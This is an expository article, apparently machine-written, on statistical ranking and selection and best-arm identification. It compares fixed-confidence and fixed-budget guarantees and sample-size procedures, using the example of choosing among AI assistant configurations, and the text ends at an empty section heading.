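# Fixed-confidence and fixed-budget ranking and selection, and their use in choosing among AI system configurations

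## Finding the best candidate from noisy evaluations

Ranking and selection is the statistical problem of finding the best of a finite set of candidates when each evaluation is noisy. Examples include an agronomist choosing among grain varieties, an engineer comparing factory layouts by simulation, and a developer deciding which one of several versions of an AI assistant to release. Machine learning researchers call this problem best-arm identification. *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (Li and Wan, 2026) lists clinical trials, algorithm tuning and neural network design among the problem's applications.

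A chooser must find the best of k candidates, where k is at least two. Each candidate has a true mean, which is the average result it would give over an endless run of evaluations, and the best candidate is the one with the largest true mean. The chooser does not know the true means. A single evaluation, or sample, gives a result that varies by chance around the candidate's true mean. The samples are independent, so one result does not change the odds of the next. After some number of samples the chooser names one candidate, and only the quality of that choice counts. If two candidates tie for best, naming either is correct.

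### Why the highest average can mislead

Take a developer with four configurations of an assistant. A configuration is a candidate that is one complete setting of an AI system, including its model, prompt, tools and parameters. To test one, the developer draws a task at random from the kind of work the assistant will do, runs the configuration on it and records a pass or a fail. That result is a binary score, and a configuration's true mean is then its success rate over all such tasks. Suppose the true rates are these:

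| Configuration | True success rate | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | – |
| B | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The developer sees none of these numbers. The gap in the last column is the difference between the best candidate's true mean and another's.

Suppose the developer runs A and B on 100 tasks each, drawn separately for each configuration. On average A passes 80 and B passes 75, but both counts vary. The difference between the two observed pass rates has a variance of (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 100, or 0.003475, and a standard deviation of about 0.059. The true difference is 0.05, less than one standard deviation, so chance can easily reverse the order. By the normal approximation, B finishes strictly ahead in about 17.5 percent of such experiments and ties with A in nearly 5 percent more. If a coin toss settles the ties, the developer picks B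 over A about one time in five.

Testing all four configurations on 100 tasks each makes a wrong choice slightly more likely, because C can now also score highest by chance. The developer picks A about 78 percent of the time, B about 19 percent and C about 3 percent, and almost never picks D.

More testing reduces the chance of choosing the wrong candidate faster than it reduces the error in each candidate's estimated performance. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, explain that when extreme results are rare enough, the probability that the wrong candidate has the highest average falls exponentially with the number of samples, while the error in each average shrinks only with the square root of that number. Increasing the number of tasks per configuration from 100 to 1,600 cuts the standard error of A's observed rate from four percentage points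 to one, but it cuts the chance that B overtakes A from one in five to roughly one in 3,000.

Telling two means apart takes on the order of one over the gap squared samples (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*). Separating A from B therefore takes roughly four times as many tasks as separating A from C, and roughly sixteen times as many as separating A from D. If B's true rate were 0.79, B would score higher than A in about 43% of experiments with 100 tasks each, so choosing the higher scorer would not be much better than tossing a coin.

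### Measuring how good a choice is

The 78 percent above is a probability of correct selection, or PCS: the probability, over the noise in the samples, that the procedure returns the truly best candidate. The error probability is one minus PCS. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, write it as

PCS(μ) = P(select the best candidate | μ),

where μ is the list of true means. The condition on μ is easy to overlook. PCS describes a procedure applied to a particular problem, so the same 400 tests that give 78 percent for these four configurations would give less for four that lay closer together. Nor is it a statement about the candidate the developer happens to have picked. That candidate either is the best or is not.

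PCS also counts all wrong choices equally, even though releasing B instead of A loses five successes per hundred tasks and releasing D loses twenty. An alternative measure is the expected loss from the choice, which simulation researchers call expected opportunity cost and bandit researchers call expected simple regret. In the example it is about 0.19 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.10, or 1.3 percentage points of success rate, which sounds much less alarming than a 22 percent chance of error. The two measures move together. For scores between 0 and 1, Audibert and colleagues show that the expected regret is at most the error probability and at least the error probability times the smallest gap. A user who would accept any nearly best candidate can instead use the probability of good selection, which counts a choice as a success if it falls within a stated distance of the best.

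### Scores and preferences

Many of an assistant's outputs can't be graded as pass or fail. Two summaries of the same report may both be acceptable, and the only available evidence may be that a reader liked one better. A binary preference is a judge's choice between two candidates' outputs, without a measure of how much better the chosen one is. The judge may be a person or another model.

In *Thompson Sampling Procedures for Ranking and Selection with Pairwise Comparisons*, Li, Yücesan and Chen (2024) model a judge's comparison of two candidates as the toss of a weighted coin. Candidate i beats candidate j with a fixed probability p(i,j), and otherwise j beats i. The gap between the two candidates is then the distance of p(i,j) from one half, where the judge favors neither.

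Unlike a score, a preference involves two candidates, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Four configurations make six pairs and 100 make 4,950, so testing every pair thoroughly soon becomes impractical. The meaning of "best" must also be reconsidered, because a judge may on average prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The success rates in the example do not determine any of the win probabilities, because a judge who likes fluent prose could favour B over A even though A succeeds more often.

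### The three parts of a procedure

Every selection procedure consists of a sampling rule, which determines which candidate to test next, a stopping rule, which determines when testing ends, and a selection rule, which determines which candidate to select. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) define a strategy this way in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, and allow each decision to depend only on results already observed.

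The developer's plan so far is to test the four configurations equally often, stop after 400 tests, and choose the one with the highest pass rate. The developer can change each part of this plan independently. After 50 tasks each, A will typically have about 40 passes and D about 30. Further tests of D would add little information, so a better sampling rule would assign them to A and B. A different stopping rule could end the experiment early if one configuration pulled far ahead, or extend it if two stayed level. Such a rule needs care, because a developer who checks the scores after every task has many chances to mistake a lucky lead for a real one.

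The selection rule is usually the easiest of the three. Hong and colleagues note that one can always pick the candidate with the largest average when the samples run out, so the main difficulty is deciding how to divide the samples among candidates. This applies to scores, but with preferences, a candidate's average depends on which opponents it was compared with.

### Selection is not reward while learning

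Best-arm identification grew out of a different problem, the multi-armed bandit, which is named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts and tries to win as much as possible over a long run of plays. Playing a poor machine costs money, so the gambler has to balance exploring the machines against exploiting the one that looks best. The usual measure of failure is cumulative regret, the total expected payout lost over the run by not always playing the best arm.

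In selection, only the final choice counts, not the payouts during testing. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two trials. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test patients themselves need a cure, and each wrong treatment does harm. A cosmetics firm comparing formulas for a cream finishes testing before sales begin, and it cares only about the formula it finally sells. Running AI configurations on a private set of tasks is like the cosmetics trial, while experimenting on live users is closer to the disease trial.

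Bubeck and colleagues prove that a good method for the gambler does not do well at selection in the long run: the lower the cumulative regret a method guarantees, the higher the lower bound on its simple regret. A method with very low cumulative regret must nearly abandon the arms that look inferior, so the number of times it tests them grows only with the logarithm of the total. If A is better but begins with an unlucky streak, such a method turns to B and seldom returns to A. Its expected simple regret can therefore fall no faster than polynomially with the number of samples, while under equal sampling it falls exponentially. This result concerns large numbers of samples, however, and they also find that methods built for reward can beat equal sampling when the number is small or moderate. A developer who can run only a few hundred tests cannot rule out those methods on this ground alone.

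### Two literatures, two vocabularies

Statisticians in the first half of the twentieth century who compared several grains or drugs commonly tested whether all of them had the same mean. If they rejected that hypothesis, they still did not know which one to plant or prescribe. Edward Paulson raised this complaint in 1949. According to *History of Seeking Better Solutions, aka Simulation Optimization* (Fu and Henderson, 2017), Paulson suggested several guarantees that one might want but gave no practical sampling rule for achieving them. Robert Bechhofer supplied one in 1954 for normally distributed results with known variances. He showed how many observations to take from each population so that the ranking would be correct with a chosen probability, provided that the means differed by specified amounts.

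Field trials and clinical trials were slow, so the early procedures worked in batches. Computer simulation made samples easy to produce one at a time, and from the 1990s researchers increasingly designed procedures that adjust after each result. Adoption had been slow until then, partly because the older guarantees were practical only for about ten candidates. Later procedures screen out clearly inferior candidates early, and some run on many processors at once. Hong and colleagues give the example of a scheduling problem with three decisions and 50 options for each, which makes 125,000 candidates. AI configurations multiply in the same way, so five models, ten prompts and four sets of tools make 200.

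Bandit researchers meanwhile came to the selection problem separately. Fu and Henderson regret how little the two communities had learned from each other, given that both lines of work go back to Bechhofer. One result is that they use different terms for the same ideas.

| Meaning | Ranking and selection | Best-arm identification |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Alternative, system, design | Arm |
| One sample | Replication, observation | Pull, draw |
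| Sampling rule | Allocation rule | Sampling rule, allocation strategy |
| Selection rule | Selection rule, implementation decision | Decision rule, recommendation |
| Error probability | Probability of incorrect or false selection | Probability of error |
| Average loss from the choice | Expected opportunity cost | Expected simple regret |
| Error level set in advance | Fixed-precision | Fixed-confidence |
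| Learning from preferences | Selection with pairwise comparisons | Dueling bandits |

The two groups also differ in their assumptions about noise. Simulation researchers usually assume that results are normally distributed with unknown variances, while bandit researchers usually assume that they are bounded, or at least no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution of known spread. A procedure needs some such assumption to work on every problem. Glynn and Juneja prove that when results have no upper limit and the user knows too little about their extremes, any procedure that holds the error probability below a fixed level needs infinitely many samples on average. This problem doesn't arise with binary scores, which can only be 0 or 1.

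A developer has to trade the cost of testing against the risk of a wrong choice. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) proposes measuring both on one scale, usually money, and minimising the expected total. Most procedures instead have the user limit one in advance, then try to minimise the other. A fixed-confidence procedure samples until it can keep the error probability at or below a set level, delta. A fixed-budget procedure takes a set number of samples, T, and aims to make the error probability as small as possible.

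## What each guarantee promises

A fixed-confidence guarantee covers a whole class of problems at once. If μ is again the list of true means and M is the class of problems that the procedure's designer allows for, the guarantee is

for every μ in M: P(the procedure returns a wrong candidate | μ) ≤ delta.

The number of samples, τ, is random. It depends on the noise and on the unknown gaps, so the developer with four configurations can't know in advance how many tasks a 5 percent error level will take.

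The guarantee depends on the class M as well as on delta. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, treat M as something known beforehand, such as that every result lies between 0 and 1. If a provider changes one of the four models halfway through the tests, the samples no longer come from a problem in M and the bound no longer applies. Their definition also counts an error only if the procedure stops, so a procedure that ran forever would meet it without naming a candidate. Designers therefore prove a second result about τ, for instance that τ exceeds some number of samples, which depends on the gaps, with probability at most delta.

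With a fixed budget of T samples, the error probability is

e(T, μ) = P(the procedure returns a wrong candidate after T samples | μ).

With a fixed budget, the probability of a wrong selection depends on the true means, which the user does not know beforehand. Suppose the developer runs 6,400 tests, 1,600 on each configuration. At B's true rate of 0.75, B scores higher than A in about one in 3,000 such experiments. If B's rate were 0.79, it would do so in about 24 percent of them.

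Error bounds have the same weakness, because they depend on gaps that the developer has to assume. When scores lie between 0 and 1 and each candidate gets n tests, the error probability can be bounded with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its mean. The bound is the sum of exp(−nΔ²) over the inferior candidates, where Δ is the candidate's gap. If the developer assumes that each of three rivals trails A by at least 0.05, the bound for 1,600 tests each is 3 × exp(−4), or 5.5 percent. If the developer assumes only 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Bounds for elimination procedures, which drop weak candidates along the way, also contain a constant computed from the gaps. Results about ever larger budgets don't help either, because they hold the problem fixed while T grows, as Li and Wan's definition of consistency does. Whatever T the developer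 picks, some problem has a gap small enough to keep the error probability near one half.

A fixed-budget procedure does not certify its answer. It names a winner when the samples run out, whether that winner led by 300 tasks or by one, and Balagopalan and colleagues note that the setting does not require certification. A user who wants an error level has to add an assumption about the gaps. Chick and colleagues point out that in the classical case of normal results with equal, known variances, assuming a smallest gap means that each budget corresponds to exactly one error level, so either can be converted into the other.

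### The indifference zone

Fixed-confidence procedures have relied on the same assumption since Bechhofer, because a procedure with a fixed number of samples cannot meet the guarantee without it. Hong and colleagues explain why in terms of hypothesis tests, but the argument is short for two candidates. Suppose a procedure always takes 1,000 samples and delta is 0.05. It must pick A at least 95 percent of the time if A is better than B by any amount, however small, and at most 5 percent of the time if B is better by any amount. But the probability of picking A normally changes smoothly with the true means, so it cannot drop abruptly from 95 to 5 percent at the point where the means are tied.

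Bechhofer's solution was to leave the close problems out of the class. The user chooses a number d, the smallest difference worth detecting. Problems in which the runner-up trails by less than d make up the indifference zone, and all others make up the preference zone. The guarantee then reads

for every μ in which the best candidate leads by at least d: PCS(μ) ≥ 1 − delta.

The designer can now work out the hardest problem that remains and choose enough samples for it. The target must be higher than 1/k, as *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) specifies, since a random pick already achieves 1/k. (Simulation papers usually write δ for this smallest difference and α for the error level, which can confuse anyone coming from the bandit literature.)

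The alternative is to keep the close problems in the guarantee and let τ grow without limit as the gap narrows, as Garivier and Kaufmann's stopping rules do. The user then doesn't need to choose d, but may have to run a very long experiment to separate two equally useful candidates.

### Correct selection and good selection

The indifference-zone guarantee doesn't cover problems outside the preference zone, which are likely to occur. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, object that nobody can check whether a real problem lies in the preference zone, and that with many candidates the best one probably has close rivals. Outside that zone, the procedure isn't even guaranteed to stop. A cautious user can shrink d to cover more problems, but the procedure then spends samples on precision that nobody needs.

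They argue for a guarantee on the probability of good selection, or PGS:

for every μ: P(the selected candidate's mean is within d of the best | μ) ≥ 1 − delta.

Here d is a tolerance. It describes which choices the user would accept, and no longer which problems the guarantee covers.

The near-tie between A at 0.80 and B at 0.79 shows how PCS and PGS differ. With 1,600 tests of each configuration, PCS is only about 76 percent. With d set at 0.02, PGS is above 99.9 percent, because nearly every error is releasing B, which loses one success per hundred tasks. If B's rate were 0.7999, PCS would fall to about 50 percent. If it were exactly 0.80, either choice would count as correct and PCS would rise to nearly 100 percent, although the developer would be no better off.

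Good selection also needs no assumption about the gaps, even with a sample size fixed in advance. Eckman and Henderson show in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* (2018) that, for scores between 0 and 1, testing each candidate (2/d²) ln(2k/delta) times and choosing the highest average is enough. A candidate at least d worse than the best can finish ahead of it only if the worse candidate's average is at least d/2 too high or the best candidate's average is at least d/2 too low. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that at least one of these happens is at most delta/k. There are at most k − 1 such candidates, so the total chance of error stays below delta. With four configurations, a delta of 0.05 and a d of 0.05, each configuration needs about 4,060 tasks. Reducing d to 0.02 raises that to about 25,400. These numbers are conservative, but they hold for any true rates. The case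 for good selection is stronger still with thousands of candidates. *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2023) notes that finding the single best at that scale may be prohibitively difficult, while finding a good one is generally easier.

A PGS guarantee implies the indifference-zone guarantee, since in the preference zone only the best candidate is good. The reverse does not hold, even though extra good candidates might seem to make a good choice easier. Eckman and Henderson show this with a procedure designed as a counterexample. It picks the candidate with the highest average if that candidate is clearly ahead, but if the top two are close, it picks at random among the others. This procedure satisfies the indifference-zone guarantee but does badly whenever two good candidates are close together.

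No one would use that procedure, and the reverse does hold for ordinary procedures that sample each candidate independently and eliminate none before the end. Eliminating candidates earlier makes the reverse harder to prove. In an example that Eckman and Henderson take from Anthony Hayter, a procedure tests three candidates briefly, drops the lowest and tests the other two at great length. If the worst candidate improves a little, the procedure drops the best one in the first round more often, and the middle candidate then wins more often. Because of such interactions, it was still unknown in 2018 whether Kim and Nelson's sequential procedure guarantees good selection, and the published proof was wrong. Some procedures with elimination do have a valid proof, including one for parallel computers in *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (2015).

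### How much a wrong choice costs

Delta limits how often a procedure errs but not how much is lost when it does, though people sometimes assume it limits both. With a delta of 0.05, a procedure could return D in 5 percent of runs and lose twenty successes per hundred tasks each time. A sensible procedure would seldom choose D because of how it works, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that. A PGS guarantee doesn't limit the loss either, and Eckman and Henderson leave open how bad a bad selection can be under procedures with that guarantee.

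Expected opportunity cost measures the damage directly:

EOC(μ) = E[best mean − selected candidate's mean | μ].

In the near-tie with 1,600 tests each, the expected opportunity cost (EOC) is about 0.24 × 0.01, or a quarter of a percentage point. When only preferences are available, Li and colleagues measure the loss in average probability of winning. Limiting EOC also limits the probability of a bad selection, because the probability of good selection (PGS) is at least 1 − EOC/d. With d at 0.02, this bound is 88 percent, far below the true figure, because it must hold even if every loss comes from a candidate exactly d behind the best.

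Unlike the error probability, EOC has a useful upper limit even when the gaps are unknown. As the gap grows, a wrong choice loses more but becomes less likely. Chick and colleagues calculate the gap at which the product of loss and error probability is greatest for normally distributed results. With two candidates, that gap is about 0.75 standard errors of the difference between the averages. The procedure then errs 22.6 percent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.17 standard errors. For two configurations with 1,600 pass-or-fail tests each, the standard error is at most 0.018, so the expected loss is at most about 0.3 percentage points whatever the true success rates. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore put a limit on the expected loss without knowing how likely a wrong choice is.

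### Whether this particular choice is right

When a fixed-confidence procedure with a delta of 0.05 has named B, the chance that B is the wrong choice can be higher than 5 percent. Suppose a team compares an existing configuration with a new one on 1,000 occasions, using a procedure that errs exactly 5 percent of the time on every problem, and the existing configuration is truly better on 900 of them. On average, the procedure picks the new one wrongly 45 times and rightly 95 times. When it picks the new configuration, it is therefore wrong in 45 cases out of 140, or 32 percent. When it picks the existing one, it is wrong in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The error rate over all 1,000 occasions is still 5 percent.

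Delta is a frequentist quantity. It holds the problem fixed and imagines repeating the whole procedure, with a possibly different choice each time. The chance that a particular choice is right is a Bayesian quantity and requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible problems before testing. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution, and the posterior PCS of candidate i is

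P(i is the best | data, prior).

The posterior probability of correct selection (PCS) holds the data and the selected candidate fixed and lets the unknown means vary. If configurations A and B have true success rates of 0.80 and 0.75 and each gets 100 tests, the frequentist PCS is about 80 percent, whatever the results of a particular run. The posterior probability depends on those results. In one run, A might pass 84 tests and B 70. If the developer's prior treats all success rates as equally likely, the posterior probability that A is better is about 99 percent. In another run, A might pass 76 and B 78. The developer would then wrongly pick B, with a posterior probability of about 63 percent that B is better.

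The posterior doesn't depend on why testing stopped, a rule that Bayesian statisticians call the Stopping Rule Principle and others dispute. Eckman and Henderson (2022), in *Posterior-Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Ranking-and-Selection Procedures*, explain that a user can therefore recompute it after every sample, stop when it passes 95 percent, and still have a valid Bayesian guarantee. Such procedures tend to need fewer samples because they don't have to guard against the worst possible problem. But stopping at 95 percent posterior probability does not provide a fixed-confidence guarantee with delta = 0.05. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that, with a flat prior, this rule amounts to checking for significance after each observation and stopping at the first significant result. A procedure designed for fixed confidence needs a stricter threshold to guard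 against leads that arise by chance. *Fixed-Confidence Guarantees for Bayesian Best-Arm Identification* (2019) uses one that depends on delta and the number of samples and gets close to 1.

Like frequentist PCS, posterior PCS can need a great many samples to settle a trivial difference between near-tied systems if it is used as a stopping rule. Eckman and Henderson therefore favour posterior versions of PGS or EOC. They suggest that a reasonable limit for posterior EOC is the tolerance, d, times the allowed probability of a bad selection. For a d of 0.02 and a 5 percent error level, that limit is a tenth of a percentage point.

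### Letting costs decide how much to test

None of the guarantees determines what delta, T or the limit on EOC should be. It would be odd to use the same delta for tests that cost a hundredth of a cent and tests that cost $100,000. The third formulation, which Chick and colleagues call the economics of selection, avoids the choice by minimising the expected total of sampling costs and selection losses. The amount of testing and the error probability then follow from the costs.

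Their worked example compares a candidate of unknown value with one known to be worth 0. Single results have a standard deviation of 100,000, and the prior for the unknown value is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 45,000. If each sample costs 1, the best fixed number of samples is 207. If each costs one eighth as much, the best number is 594. When the true value is 2,000, taking 207 samples leads to the wrong choice nearly 39 percent of the time, which is a very high error rate by the standards of a fixed-confidence procedure. Under this prior, though, most values are much further from 0, and reducing the error at 2,000 to 5 percent would be worth the money only if a sample cost less than about 0.001.

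Deciding after every sample whether to continue reduces the average number of samples from 207 to about 119, and the expected total cost from 419 to about 195. The number of samples varies widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 164. The error probability at stopping also varies, because the rule requires stronger evidence to stop early, when a mistake could still be large, than to stop later.

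The approach doesn't require a prior. Chick and colleagues also use the 0.17 figure above to choose the sample size that minimises the total cost under the worst possible gap. Suppose that each percentage point of success rate is worth $10,000 to the developer, that a test costs $1, and that only A and B remain. If pass-or-fail scores are as noisy as possible, the calculation gives about 970 tests of each configuration. At ten cents a test, it gives about 4,500. The worst-case probability of picking the wrong configuration is 22.6 percent in both cases, because cheaper testing shrinks the worst-case gap but doesn't change the chance of error at that gap.

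## How fixed-confidence procedures decide when to stop

The earliest fixed-confidence procedure settles its stopping time before the first sample. Bechhofer's design of 1954 takes the same number of samples, n, from every candidate and selects the highest average. With σ² for the candidates' common, known variance and d for the smallest difference worth detecting, Hong and colleagues derive the sample size as

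n = 2h²σ² / d², rounded up.

The constant h depends on delta and the number of candidates. The hardest case the guarantee covers is when every inferior candidate trails the best by exactly d, and h is chosen so that the probability of any of them finishing ahead in that case is delta.

For the developer's four configurations, let d and delta both be 0.05. Pass-or-fail scores aren't normal, but averages of several hundred of them nearly are, and their variance is at most 0.25 whatever the success rate. A simple way to get h is to use Bonferroni's inequality, by which the chance of at least one of several errors is at most the sum of their separate chances. The best configuration has three rivals, so each comparison is allowed a third of the 5 percent, or 1.67 percent. That corresponds to an h of 2.128, so n is 2 × 2.128² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 906 tasks per configuration and about 3,620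 in all. The exact value of h, which allows for the fact that all three comparisons involve the same best configuration, is about 2.06 and gives about 850 tasks each, so about 6 percent of the tasks under the Bonferroni split are unnecessary.

If the developer wants to detect a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.05, each configuration needs 25 times as many tasks, or about 22,600, because the formula divides by d². The later procedures in this section use samples more efficiently, but the number they need still scales with 1/d².

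Rinott extended the design in 1978 to variances that are unknown and differ between candidates. His two-stage procedure first takes n0 samples from each candidate and calculates that candidate's sample variance, S². It then brings each candidate up to a total of h²S²/d² samples, with a larger constant h that allows for error in the variance estimates. With a first stage of 100 tasks, the developer would need roughly 2,800 tasks in all, fewer than 3,620 because the true variances are below 0.25. D would get about 840 tasks and A about 560, because D's success rate of 0.60 gives noisier scores than A's 0.80 and Rinott's formula ignores how far behind D is.

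### Dropping candidates along the way

Sequential elimination uses the averages as well as the variances. Edward Paulson proposed it in 1964 for known, equal variances, and Kim and Nelson (2001), in *A fully sequential procedure for indifference-zone selection in simulation*, adapted it to unknown and unequal ones. Their procedure also begins with n0 samples from each candidate. For every pair it calculates S², now the sample variance of the difference between the two candidates' results, and it sets

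h² = (n0 − 1) × [(2 delta / (k − 1))^(−2/(n0 − 1)) − 1].

From then on it compares running totals. After n samples from each candidate, it drops any candidate whose total trails that of some survivor by more than

h²S² / (2d) − dn/2,

or by anything at all once this allowance has fallen to zero. It then takes one more sample from each survivor and checks again, until only one remains.

With n0 at 100, h² is about 7.04. If the variance estimates are close to the truth, the allowance for D against A starts at about 28 passes and shrinks by one pass every 40 tasks. D falls behind A by one pass every five tasks on average, so the procedure usually eliminates D after about 130 tasks. It eliminates C after about 210 and B after about 330. The whole experiment takes around 1,000 tasks, of which D uses 130, compared with 906 for D under Bechhofer's design.

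On a graph of the difference in totals against n, the allowances on the two sides form a triangle that narrows to a point, and the procedure keeps sampling a pair while the difference stays inside. Hong and Nelson (2005) note that this kind of elimination needs fewer samples on average than Rinott's procedure. Because the triangle closes, sampling must end, which for A and B happens after at most about 980 tasks each, even if their true rates are equal. Checking after every sample is safe because Kim and Nelson chose the triangle's slope and height to limit the chance that the difference leaves on the wrong side at any n.

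Without a d, the allowance can't shrink to zero, because the runner-up may be arbitrarily close to the best. Hong and colleagues describe a 2016 procedure whose allowance instead keeps growing, faster than random fluctuations in the total but more slowly than n. Any real gap adds a fixed amount to the total per sample on average, so the total eventually exceeds the allowance.

Bandit researchers usually get the same effect from confidence intervals. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a 2019 textbook, gives the rule for two candidates: alternate between them until the upper end of one interval falls below the lower end of the other, then abandon the lower one. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality provides the intervals. If each average after n samples gets a margin of

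r(n) = √( ln(π²kn² / (3 delta)) / (2n) )

on either side, then with probability at least 1 − delta every interval contains its true mean at every n, and the procedure never drops the best candidate. The n² inside the logarithm pays for the endless checking, by giving each later check a smaller share of delta.

This guarantee needs no normal approximation and no d, but it takes many tasks. If the averages sit near their true values, D is eliminated after about 970 tasks, C after about 4,500 and B after about 20,300, for a total of about 46,000 across all configurations. The total is high partly because the n² term is crude and partly because the procedure judges each configuration separately. Two intervals separate only when the gap exceeds the sum of both margins, although the two averages are unlikely to err in opposite directions at once. Testing the difference directly avoids the extra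 tasks that separate intervals require.

### The fewest samples that can suffice

Garivier and Kaufmann prove a lower bound on the expected number of samples for any procedure that keeps its probability of error below delta on every problem with a single best candidate, however small the gap between the best and the second best. They prove it with a change of measure, which compares the real problem with a hypothetical one that has a different best candidate.

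Suppose A and B have success rates of 0.80 and 0.75. In a second problem, both rates are close to 0.775, but B's is slightly higher. A procedure with a delta of 0.05 must return A at least 95 percent of the time in the first problem and at most 5 percent of the time in the second. Only the test results can show which problem it faces, so it must collect enough of them to distinguish the two before it stops. If it usually stopped sooner, it would often be wrong in at least one of the problems.

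The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one result helps to tell the problems apart. For pass-or-fail scores with true rate x, when the alternative is y, it is

kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

Each test of A contributes kl(0.80, 0.775), or about 0.0018, and each test of B contributes about the same. In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) proved that the expected sum of these contributions over all tests must be at least kl(delta, 1 − delta), where delta is the allowed error probability. This is 2.65 when delta is 0.05, so A and B together need nearly 1,500 tests on average. To rule out D, the procedure has to exclude the possibility that D's rate is near 0.79. Each test of D contributes about 0.096, over fifty times as much as a test of B contributes towards separating B from A, so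 D needs very few tests.

Garivier and Kaufmann combine all the imaginary problems into one bound:

E[τ] ≥ T*(μ) × kl(delta, 1 − delta), where

1 / T*(μ) = max over w of min over λ of Σ wᵢ kl(μᵢ, λᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the share of samples given to candidate i, and λ ranges over all problems in which a different candidate is best. The minimum gives the λ that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum gives the shares that rule it out fastest. For the four configurations, the best shares are about 47 percent for A, 45 percent for B, 7 percent for C and less than 2 percent for D. T* is about 610, so a procedure needs at least about 1,600 tasks on average.

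Kim and Nelson's procedure needs only about 1,000 samples because it doesn't have to guarantee a correct choice when the lead is smaller than 0.05. To rule out B, it has to exclude an imaginary problem in which B leads by 0.05, rather than one in which B is barely ahead. That problem differs twice as much from the actual one, so excluding it takes about a quarter as many samples. Developers for whom smaller gaps really don't matter can therefore save a great deal of testing.

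### Tracking the best shares

The best share of samples for each candidate depends on the true means, which are unknown. After each result, Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop algorithm updates the observed averages, calculates the shares that would be best if those averages were exact, and samples the candidate furthest below its share. Unlucky early results could make a good candidate look poor, leaving it with too few samples to correct the mistake. To prevent this, the algorithm ignores the shares and samples any candidate that has fewer than about √t samples, where t is the total so far.

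To decide when to stop, the algorithm compares the leader with each rival by a likelihood ratio. It finds the success rates that fit the results best, then the rates that fit best if the leader is assumed to be no better than the rival, and takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods. For pass-or-fail scores this comes to

Z = N₁ kl(p₁, m) + N₂ kl(p₂, m),

where N₁ and N₂ are the two sample counts, p₁ and p₂ the observed pass rates, and m the pass rate of both sets of results together. Sampling ends when the leader's Z exceeds ln(2t(k − 1)/delta) against every rival.

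Suppose that A has passed 800 of 1,000 tasks and B 750 of 1,000, and that C and D have had 200 tests between them. Z for A against B is 3.6, below the threshold of 12.5, so the algorithm keeps testing. An ordinary one-sided significance test on the same results would give a p-value of 0.004, low enough that most people would have stopped.

As delta approaches zero, the expected number of samples divided by ln(1/delta) approaches T*, the smallest value that the lower bound allows. Garivier and Kaufmann call this asymptotic optimality, but it is of little use for predicting sample sizes at ordinary values of delta. At the 5 percent level, Z grows on average by about one for every 610 tasks and doesn't catch up with the threshold until about 8,400 tasks.

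| Procedure | Lead it assumes | Tasks for D | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bechhofer, with Bonferroni split | at least 0.05 | 906 | 3,620 |
| Rinott | at least 0.05 | 840 | 2,800 |
| Kim and Nelson | at least 0.05 | 130 | 1,000 |
| Confidence intervals | none | 970 | 46,000 |
| Track-and-Stop | none | 140 | 8,400 |

These are approximate averages for true rates of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60. These rates suit the first three procedures because B trails by exactly the 0.05 those procedures assume. If B's rate were 0.79, the procedures would finish in a similar time, but their guarantee would no longer apply.

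In Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations, Track-and-Stop did much better than one would expect from the 8,400 figure. They set delta at 0.1 and used four candidates with success rates of 0.50, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40. Over 3,000 runs, their two versions of the algorithm averaged 3,968 and 4,052 samples, while elimination by separate confidence intervals averaged 9,590. But the Track-and-Stop averages correspond to a lower stopping threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/delta), which they recommend from experience but their theory did not cover. With the proven threshold, the same problem would take about 13,000 samples.

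Much of Track-and-Stop's advantage came from the likelihood ratio rather than its sampling shares. Replacing the separate intervals with the likelihood ratio, while keeping the elimination schedule, cut the average from 9,590 samples to 4,516. The shares mattered more on a second problem, with a best rate of 0.30 and four rivals between 0.18 and 0.21. Elimination with the likelihood ratio took 3,078 samples, while Track-and-Stop took about 1,400. An elimination procedure has to sample its last two survivors equally often, but here the best candidate should get a third more samples than the runner-up.

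Track-and-Stop-style procedures can also use elimination. *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (2022) proves that, with the same sampling rule and threshold, stopping by elimination never happens later than stopping by the likelihood ratio. The benefit is modest when delta is small. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Elimination in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2026), elimination leaves the main term, proportional to ln(1/delta), unchanged and provably improves only a term that grows roughly with the square root of ln(1/delta).

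### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

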